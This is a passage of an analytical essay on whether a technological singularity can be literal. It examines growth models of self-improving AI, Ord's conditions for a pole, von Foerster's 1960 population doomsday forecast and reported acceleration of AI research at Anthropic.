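Kurzweil conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and he shifted his claim from the curve's shape to its consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network again doubled three times, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the effects were far more profound. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the growth curve alone does not determine the important date, which also depends on the level at which a technology begins to matter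 to people.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave the most exact version of the verbal objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He contrasted the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) with the exponential 2^t and noted that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. He called this objection a quibble, defined the technological singularity as the start of runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence, and gave separate reasons for doubting that it would happen. Like Naam, he did not doubt that machines would become superhuman, and he expected this within 30 or 40 years.

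### Felten's argument and Christiano's answer

Naam asserted that no quantity would become infinite, and the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten offered a reason in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. The piece, published on 3 January 2018, was the first of four posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this. He added that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, and that even most faster-than-exponential growth, such as Kurzweil's double exponential, never reaches infinity.

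Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, challenged the empirical claim in a comment under the post. He wrote that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over longer periods. His example was population, whose growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates, the doubling time falls from about 69,000 years to about 70. Christiano said this pattern fits the simplest endogenous growth models, in which growth causes further growth (for example, more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people).

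The comment cites no data, but if the figures are even roughly correct, Felten's "virtually nothing" is wrong. They don't establish a literal singularity, because a growth rate can rise for thousands of years and then level off. Christiano himself wrote that rates cannot keep rising indefinitely, because technological progress will slow and resources will run short. He thought the useful question was whether humanity has already reached those limits or still has room to grow at 10% or even 100% a year. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, in about seven at 10%, and every year at 100%. He said most people would call a very large increase in the growth rate a singularity. So the two men agreed that nothing would become infinite, but disagreed about whether faster-than-exponential growth could resume.

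The following day, again for Princeton CITP, Felten wrote that he had "ruled out" faster-than-exponential growth, although his first post said only that he knew of no reason to expect it. He then asked whether self-improvement would produce even exponential growth, and used computer chess to suggest that it might not. Chess programs had gained Elo points (the standard rating of playing strength) at a steady pace for more than 30 years, while their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially. If designing machines is like this, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows like T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linearly.

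Felten admitted that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he reported a separate objection from some readers, that steady gains in Elo may really be exponential gains in quality. The rating formula offers some support for this. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. In the standard formula, each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves its odds exponentially.

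This choice of scale changes Felten's conclusion. If skill is measured by odds, both the inputs to chess and the output have grown exponentially, so skill is a power of the resources used. If such a power replaces the logarithm in his equation, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time when the exponent is above 1. The chess record fits both versions, so it cannot show which kind of growth self-improvement would produce.

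Current measures of AI progress have the same ambiguity. A 2026 essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares two of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, rises in a shallow straight line. The time horizon used by the research organisation METR curves upward. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from the model Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, 4.6, would be larger than all the progress before it.

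Naam said that "the graph" would not go to infinity, but he did not say what it would plot. Whether a graph goes to infinity can depend on its scale. If x becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, but x/(1 + x) reaches only 1. Both Naam and his opponents therefore need to base their claims about infinity on a quantity whose units mean something in themselves, such as people, dollars or calculations per second.

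### Whether a singularity needs an infinity

Naam's description of a pole is also inaccurate, because no value jumps from a finite number to infinity. A quantity growing hyperbolically toward a pole 20 years away would grow ever faster for two decades, and a week before the pole it would be about a thousand times its original size. A sudden jump is a discontinuity, which need not involve infinity. "In an eye blink" describes the fast take-off that Naam and Dvorsky were arguing about better than it describes division by zero.

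A singularity in mathematics doesn't have to involve infinity either, as the corner in the graph of the absolute value of x shows. Felten produced a similar corner in his fourth post (Freedom to Tinker, 10 January 2018). He considered a task that people do with a constant error rate while the machines' error rate falls exponentially. Suppose people get 5% of answers wrong, the machines' error rate halves every year, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. As long as people are better, each decision is worth 0.95. Once the machines draw level, the value rises to 0.975 after one year and 0.9875 after two, and it never exceeds 1. Felten used this graph to argue against an explosion, since most of the gain comes in one brief step. Yet the slope jumps from zero to a positive number when the machines overtake people, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

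That makes the word defensible, but only by applying it to ordinary events. Chess had a corner of this kind when programs overtook the best human players, and so does any task in which a better method replaces an old one. Defenders who want "singularity" to mark a unique event in history must specify a rarer kind of irregularity.

The objection is right that it is a mistake to infer that something will become infinite because machines surpass people, or to call exponential growth a mathematical singularity. It doesn't apply to forecasts of a large, fast and finite change. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. He rejects it because he finds its assumptions about growth poorly supported, and his argument doesn't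 depend on the name.

Naam's second definition is a bigger problem for his argument than the first. If a singularity in physics is a breakdown of models, nothing in the world has to be infinite, and most physicists already interpret the singularity of a black hole this way. The remark about graphs is then irrelevant. To show that smarter-than-human AI would not be a singularity in this sense, Naam would have to show that people's models of the future would still work after it arrived.

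He argued in the essay that corporations already have far more than human intelligence and work on increasing it. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the doubling time of Moore's law stayed roughly constant. This is a fair example of a feedback loop that did not run away. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because the people who make a corporation's decisions are individually no smarter than the people trying to forecast those decisions.

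## The view that the word can be meant literally

In some models of self-improvement, the modelled quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Anyone who accepts such a model can call that date a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and Naam's objection to the word no longer applies. The argument is then about the model's assumptions, especially how quickly each generation of machines can produce the next.

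### A computer that does its own research

Suppose every two years of research doubles the speed of computers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then work twice as fast, so they finish another two years' worth of research in one year, and the next two years' worth in six months. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years altogether, and the computers pass every finite speed before the fourth year ends.

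Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, published a model of this kind in 1985, and Yudkowsky used the same halving series in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. The version with these numbers comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, published by the research organisation Forethought on 28 August 2026. Ord adds that Moravec later found that the argument still works if the speed grows more slowly than doubling each time. If the nth machine is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) years, which is about 3.3. If it is only n times as fast, the total has no limit, and a million generations take about 29 years.

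Research advances arrive irregularly, so *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) replaces the fixed intervals with random ones. Each improvement multiplies capability by some factor, and the average rate of improvements rises with capability. If every improvement is a doubling, and the rate starts at one every two years and doubles each time, the expected time to the pole is again four years, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 years. The paper proves that the remaining time, multiplied by the current rate of improvement, always has the same distribution, whatever happened earlier. In this example, the expected time left after one doubling is two years, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 years, so the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left.

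Forecasters may be unsure how strongly capability speeds up research. If they can't rule out strengths arbitrarily close to the threshold below which there is no pole, the probability that the pole has not arrived by time t falls only in proportion to 1/t. The average waiting time is then infinite, even if they are certain that a pole is coming.

The machine itself would never reach the pole. In Solomonoff's series, it does two years of work for every doubling, however fast it runs:

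| Doublings | Speed | Machine's own working time | Calendar time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 34 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 years | 2 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 60 years | 0.12 seconds |

The same holds for the hyperbola x = 1/(t_s − t), which satisfies dx/dt = x². If x is the machine's speed and s is its own working time, then ds/dt = x. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/ds = x, which is exponential growth. In general relativity, singularities are defined by the traveller's own clock, and by that standard the machine has no singularity ahead of it. People measure time by the calendar, so for them the singularity still occurs at the date t_s.

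The table also reveals an assumption that everything the research needs will speed up along with the programs. After 20 doublings, a day spent waiting for a chemical reaction or a delivery of parts would equal about 2,900 years of the machine's own time.

### Rising growth rates and infinite output

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion in their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every date. Only a "Type II" explosion has a pole, because output becomes infinite in finite time.

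Whether automation could make output infinite in finite time depends on what the machines do. If they do all the work of production, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, the stock grows at a rate proportional to A. Suppose A rises by 2% a year for reasons outside the model, and the stock initially grows by 5% a year. Its growth rate reaches about 10% after 35 years and 20% after 70, and keeps doubling every 35 years, but output is finite in every year.

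If machines also do the research, technology too grows at a rate of A × K. With suitable units and equal starting values, A and K remain equal, so dA/dt = A², and the solution again has a pole, where A becomes infinite at a finite time. Kurzweil had found the same sensitivity in his own equations.

Aghion and his co-authors stressed that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, and they did not predict a Type II explosion. If machines do nine tenths of a job infinitely fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job gets done only ten times faster. A literal singularity therefore requires machines to take over every essential step, including those that look minor today.

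### Why the generation time has to fall to zero

In the economists' usual equation, dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential leads to a pole. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation. If dA/dt = A log A, then A follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, and never reaches a pole. This second equation would fit a population of AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred this form because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

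Accelerating growth is poor evidence of a pole. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is consistent with a hyperbola, but also with a rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. In that second case, the quantity grows as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite.

A much wider range of growth has no pole once the mathematical model accounts for machines improving in steps. A company trains an AI model, which helps build its successor, and the successor starts to contribute only after it is built. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to travel back.

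If x starts at 1, the equation dx/dt = x² makes it infinite at t = 1. If x instead grows in steps, with each generation adding the square of the current value, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. With one generation a year, the value is 2 after one year and stays finite in every later year. This is true however large the finite steps are, because a finite number of them has a finite sum.

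A pole therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time, and proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... meets it, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does not.
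- The improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes a time of 1/n and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number, but there is no pole because the generation times shrink too slowly. In another example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. The total gain is only about 100 by time 64, but it becomes infinite at about time 100.6.

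This also corrects Felten's test for a literal singularity, which was that the doubling time must shrink to zero. That condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, where every generation takes a year, the doubling time shrinks toward zero, but the values never become infinite in a finite time. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out a pole. This holds even if generations overlap, since Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which growth depends on what capability was a fixed time earlier.

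Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. AI developers' feedback loops range from decades for a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips, to months for training a model, to seconds for rewriting the software around it. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of things to improve. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would instead be exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up to a much faster exponential as machines shorten the loop, and finally plateau. He concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a pole is the default.

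### Naam's model with a ceiling

Naam had offered a model with a very different outcome in his 2014 essay. The fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules need computing time that grows with the square of the number of particles, and he supposed that the difficulty of designing intelligence might grow the same way. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

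His figures follow if the team has an intelligence of 1 and designing an AI of intelligence I takes I² units of work. The first AI has an intelligence of 2, so the team did 4 units of work to design it. A designer of intelligence I therefore does 4I units in the same time, and its successor's intelligence satisfies I_next² = 4I. The sequence begins 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and approaches 4 without reaching it.

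The ceiling comes from the bookkeeping as much as from the square. Every generation gets the same amount of calendar time, and every designer pays the full price of its successor, as if it had to rediscover everything its predecessors knew. If knowledge accumulates and a designer pays only for the increase, the rule becomes I_next² = I² + 4I:

| Generation | Full price each time | Only the increase |
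|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| Tenth | 3.99 | 17.8 |

The gain per generation now approaches 2, so intelligence grows steadily, with no ceiling and no singularity. In the continuous version, raising I by a small amount dI takes 2I dI of work, and a designer works at a rate proportional to I. The two factors of I cancel, so I grows at a constant rate.

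The result also depends on the exponent. Naam thought there would be no takeoff unless the difficulty of design grew linearly or very nearly so. If each AI must do the full work of designing its successor, and that work grows as I^p, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p−1)) times the team's intelligence. That is 4 times for p = 2 and 8 times for p = 1.5. For p = 1.1 it is 2,048 times, and the seventh AI would already be about 40 times as intelligent as the team, which few people would describe as no takeoff.

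Naam also assumed that twice the intelligence does twice the work, but a more intelligent program might also run faster, and its owners might run more copies of it. Suppose the work done grows as I², where I is intelligence, and each new design requires only the work needed for the increase. Naam's own rule for how difficulty grows with intelligence then gives exponential growth. If the work grows as I³ instead, dI/dt is proportional to I², and I has a pole, meaning it becomes infinite in a finite time. The difficulty of simulating molecules is no guide to which of these assumptions is right. Naam's arithmetic is correct and shows that runaway self-improvement is not inevitable, but it doesn't rule it out.

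### Returns to AI research

Yudkowsky described the matter as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and called it an open problem. Economists have an equation for it, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work, since two teams rarely find twice as much as one. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For AI, researchers usually let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work a given computer can do. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, labour is proportional to A, and dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). A then has a pole, meaning it becomes infinite in finite time, if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7, for example, this happens if β is 0.5, which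 makes the power 1.2, but not if β is 0.9, which makes it 0.8.

When efficiency and labour both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labour, so it can be estimated from past data. For example, if research effort had doubled every year and efficiency every eight months, the ratio would be 1.5, which is above the threshold. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and found that software progress had probably outpaced the growth of research effort.

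That slightly favours the literalist. But companies' stocks of computers for running experiments grew over the same years, and some of the progress may be due to them rather than to researchers. If so, a self-improving system with a fixed stock of computers would get less from its extra labour than the historical ratio suggests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has argued that the debate needs experiments because the existing data and models are flawed. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, which reports this view, is more pessimistic. It argues that experiments run in the next year or two would show diminishing returns whether or not a later system could escape them, because they would use AI systems that can't carry out the whole cycle of self-improvement on their own.

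The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This lowers the odds of an explosion, but in Jones's equation it means only that β is above zero. A pole is ruled out only if β is at least as large as λ.

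Thorstad objects to modellers who assume their conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, intelligence follows dI/dt = I². Bostrom inferred the falling recalcitrance from the regular doublings of hardware under Moore's law. As *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* explains, Thorstad replied that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, so doublings of hardware can't be treated as doublings of intelligence.

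Better data might not settle the question either. Ord points out that a pole depends on how returns behave at every level of capability, whereas any measurement covers a limited range. Current returns above the threshold are evidence for a pole, but returns could later fall below it.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has defined a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and has promised stricter security and monitoring by the time it gets there. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). By early November, it was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the definition, according to *Iron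 Makes Iron*.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

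Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removal makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would help others to go faster.

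Even if the figure is exactly right, a single doubling of the pace is consistent with a future with or without a pole. If a year's progress at the old pace is one unit, the pace is now two units a year. If the pace doubles again every time the index gains two units, the intervals are 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, and the index becomes infinite in two years. If the pace doubles once a year instead, the index always stays finite. If the pace never doubles again, the graph is two straight lines that meet in October 2025. Measuring the time to each of the next two doublings would distinguish these cases.

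Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, which would be an even better test. The published findings contain a hint of these times, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August and September, and in September and October. But training runs can overlap, and the public does not know how much each model contributed to the next.

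In September 2026, six weeks before METR's report, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would trigger only 0.1 to 0.2 of another, so feedback would add between 11% and 25% to the value of the original improvement.

One of his arguments, that progress showed no sign of accelerating, looks weaker now than when he made it. It was defensible then, because the acceleration is hard to see without the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace.

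Naam's evidence about autonomy has held up better. In OpenAI's internal records, its models completed 86% of research tasks without help when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. The length of task they completed 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, the corresponding figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

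This affects the generation time because each round takes at least as long as the human part of it, as long as people have to set directions and rescue failed tasks. This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. Those using the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress roughly doubled. METR gave these informal answers little weight, but individual productivity would be expected to rise more than overall progress if the slow steps limit the speed of each round. The Indian Express quotes METR's view that fully autonomous contributions may "play a larger role soon", so the human share of the loop could shrink quickly.

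### Physical limits and what a pole can still mark

Nobody in this debate needs to believe that a machine will become infinitely capable, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes it. Besides the minimum generation time, he lists limits on what silicon chips and neural networks can do, on the data available for training, and on intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and can't predict every chaotic system.

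Energy sets another limit. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10^13 times as much power as humanity now uses, a difference of 44 doublings. If each doubling of speed in Solomonoff's series took twice the power, machines that began with all of humanity's present supply would use the Sun's entire output about seven microseconds before the pole. Light travels about two kilometres in that time, so machines spread around the Sun could not exchange a signal. Expanding to other stars would not restore that pace, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. Each pole in these models therefore becomes, at best, a finite peak in the growth rate followed by a plateau.

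People who use the word literally can answer that exponential growth also has to end, and biologists still use it to describe bacteria in a fresh dish. A hyperbola is a good model if it fits a large part of the rise better than equally simple alternatives. Some process missing from the equation must then take over before the hyperbola's pole, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. Ord compares this to the way physicists use singularities, as signs of where a theory fails.

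Aerodynamics has a good precedent, in which engineers rightly took an infinity in a formula as a warning of new behaviour. The Prandtl–Glauert rule estimates the pressures on a thin wing by multiplying their low-speed values by 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The factor is 1.67 at M = 0.8, 2.29 at M = 0.9 and infinite at M = 1. The pressures on real aircraft stay finite, but near M = 1 shock waves form and drag rises steeply.

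Other poles can occur without a dramatic change in the system being measured. The average number of tasks an AI system completes between failures is 100 at 99% reliability, 1,000 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%, when the system has merely stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, by analogy with the one at a black hole's horizon, and notes that METR's time horizon could become infinite in a similar way without the system being as intelligent as a person. Anyone who uses "singularity" literally therefore has to name the quantity that becomes infinite and say what will change when the equation fails.

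Whether Solomonoff's series can meet that demand depends on the minimum generation time. If it is a month, the machines follow the series for five doublings, until about six weeks before the pole, and then double their speed every month. The change from one doubling in two years to twelve a year therefore happens close to the predicted date. If the minimum is a year, the machines follow the series for only two doublings and then double their speed every year, so nothing distinguishes the date of the pole from any other.

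## Whether any data follow a curve that reaches infinity

A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date matters only if some real quantity follows it for long enough. World population is the best test so far. It grew faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, and in 1960 three researchers fitted a curve to it that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Records of AI progress are much shorter, but people have begun fitting the same kind of curve to them.

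### Von Foerster's doomsday

Heinz von Foerster, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science* with two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They started from a contrast between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off as the bottle fills. People can communicate and join forces, so a larger population might master its surroundings better and grow faster. The three authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, N:

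dN/dt = a N^(1 + 1/k).

This is the general law of growth with ε = 1/k, so N becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive k.

The authors fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left before 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. With a power so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola C/(t_s − t). The estimates typically lay about 7% away from it. The authors called the date "doomsday" and also an "interesting singularity", so they used the word in its literal mathematical sense. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and von Foerster's birthday was the 13th.

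They also worked out how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have been right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If a quantity really is heading for infinity at a particular date, estimates of that date should become more accurate as it gets closer.

The formula can be compared with what happened next. Figures are in billions of people.

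| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula slightly underestimated the population. Even so, according to SciTechDaily (2026), its projections were better than those of most demographers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and the real population began to fall behind it only around 1993. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026), written on the predicted day, notes that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

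The curve failed long before the totals in the table showed it. On von Foerster's curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99/τ, which was about 1.6% in 1963 and should have risen to 2.9% by 1993. The real rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then declined, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. So the supposed mechanism, in which more people means faster growth, stopped working three years after the paper appeared. But the population had been growing faster than the formula required, so the total took another thirty years to fall back to the curve. The growth rate is therefore a better first check on a hyperbolic forecast than the total.

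Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, discussed the episode in an essay published in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus reports that Birchenall considers the mathematics sound but thinks it was a mistake to treat the demographic conditions of the time as permanent. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen makes the same point about timing in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026): von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

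The historian Alan MacEachern, whose article SciTechDaily adapted, points out that people ended up doing what the paper recommended. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism for holding the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. It fell without any such mechanism, as contraception, schooling and women's employment spread.

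Von Foerster made his forecast conditional in the subtitle, where he wrote that the population would approach infinity if it grew as it had in the last two millennia. It didn't, and biology would eventually have prevented such growth anyway. On his curve, the population doubles in about half the time remaining before it reaches infinity, so by the middle of 2025 it would have had to double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is the same obstacle as the minimum generation time in Ord's analysis of self-improving machines. Population growth left the curve more than sixty years before reaching that limit, for reasons not included in the equation.

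Birchenall recommends similar caution about AI. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, he accepts that the current pace of progress may be real and important, but denies that it means growth will inevitably keep accelerating.

### A pole that moves

Forty years after von Foerster, the physicists Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). They used newer population figures, up to 1998, and added estimates of world output and several stock-market indices. They concluded that all were compatible with a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years.

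The population data alone did not settle when the curve would reach infinity. When Johansen and Sornette fixed this date, called the pole, at 2030, 2040 or 2050, they could fit the data with a power of the remaining time close to 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14 respectively. When they estimated the date as well, they got 2078 and a power of 1.9. A later pole with a higher power produces nearly the same curve over the years already observed. They acknowledged that the typical errors of rival solutions differed by at most a few per cent, too little to choose between them. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that shorten toward the pole. This let them treat some of the scatter in the data as part of the pattern, but any curve fits better with more adjustable parameters.

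Their range, 2042 to 2062, does not overlap with von Foerster's, 2021 to 2032. The comparison is loose because the later estimate also drew on economic data, but the fit to population alone had shifted even further. The best estimate shifted later by about 25 years over four decades. Because the pole of a true hyperbola is fixed, such a shift is a practical sign that a quantity no longer follows the curve.

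Johansen and Sornette treated a singularity as an idealisation that foreshadows a "fundamental and abrupt change of regime", as the infinities in the theory of boiling and freezing do. They did not expect the population to become infinite. In their data, population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the critical date, and they concluded that the change might already have begun. They defended the early start by noting that 80 years is only about 4% of the period they had studied. That margin is reasonable on a scale of two thousand years, but if a turning point 80 years early counts as a success, the forecast is hard to refute and of little use to anyone planning for a particular decade.

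Their paper also contains a finite-time singularity in which the quantity stays finite. If x satisfies x = e^(tx) and starts at 1 when t = 0, it rises to e (about 2.718) at t = 1/e (about 0.368), where only its rate of growth becomes infinite. For stock markets, by contrast, they fitted the logarithm of each index with a power of about −1 of the time remaining before t_s, so the index itself would grow like e^(C/(t_s − t)). This function has an essential singularity at t_s, the kind that Ulam's phrase literally describes, and near that date it grows faster than any function with a pole there.

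The most recent version of the analysis still fits a hyperbola, but only over three centuries. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) recommends plotting 1/N instead of N. If N follows C/(t_s − t), then 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t_s. A straight line is easier to check by eye than a steep curve, because steep curves all look much alike.

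On such a plot, the figures after about 1800 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, the population grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Even with perfect data, a fit made in 1690 would therefore have given a date 1,100 years later than today's fit does, because the date depends on an energy source that had barely come into use.

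Yakovenko says that 1/N, where N is the world population, bends away from the straight line after 2000, but the bend must have started earlier. His fitted curve implies more than 8 billion people in 1999, when the real population reached 6 billion. The gap looks modest on the chart because the fitted and actual values of 1/N are both small near the date when the curve reaches infinity.

To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaces the remaining time t_s − t in the hyperbola with √((t_s − t)² + τ²), where τ is now a constant of 32 years. Far from the pole, this makes almost no difference. At the pole, in 2030, the denominator is τ instead of zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. The new formula may soon fail too. The UN's estimate for 2026 is already above that peak, at about 8.3 billion, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.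 The formula also predicts that the population will fall after 2030 as fast as it rose, but only because the chosen square root is symmetrical around that date.

### World output

Estimated world output also accelerates over the long run, but this is weaker evidence because for most of history the figures depend heavily on population estimates. In 2020 David Roodman, an adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a growth model with random shocks to a series that begins in 10,000 BCE. In the median projection, output became infinite in 2047, though growth in recent decades had been slower than the model would predict. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, output could also collapse.

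Christiano's feedback between people and ideas may explain the slowdown, since growth should stop accelerating once extra wealth no longer produces extra people. Machines that do research could restore this feedback, as in the models of self-improvement, because a company can turn money into computers much faster than a society can turn it into educated adults. We can't tell from the old data whether this will happen, because they come from a time when only people did research.

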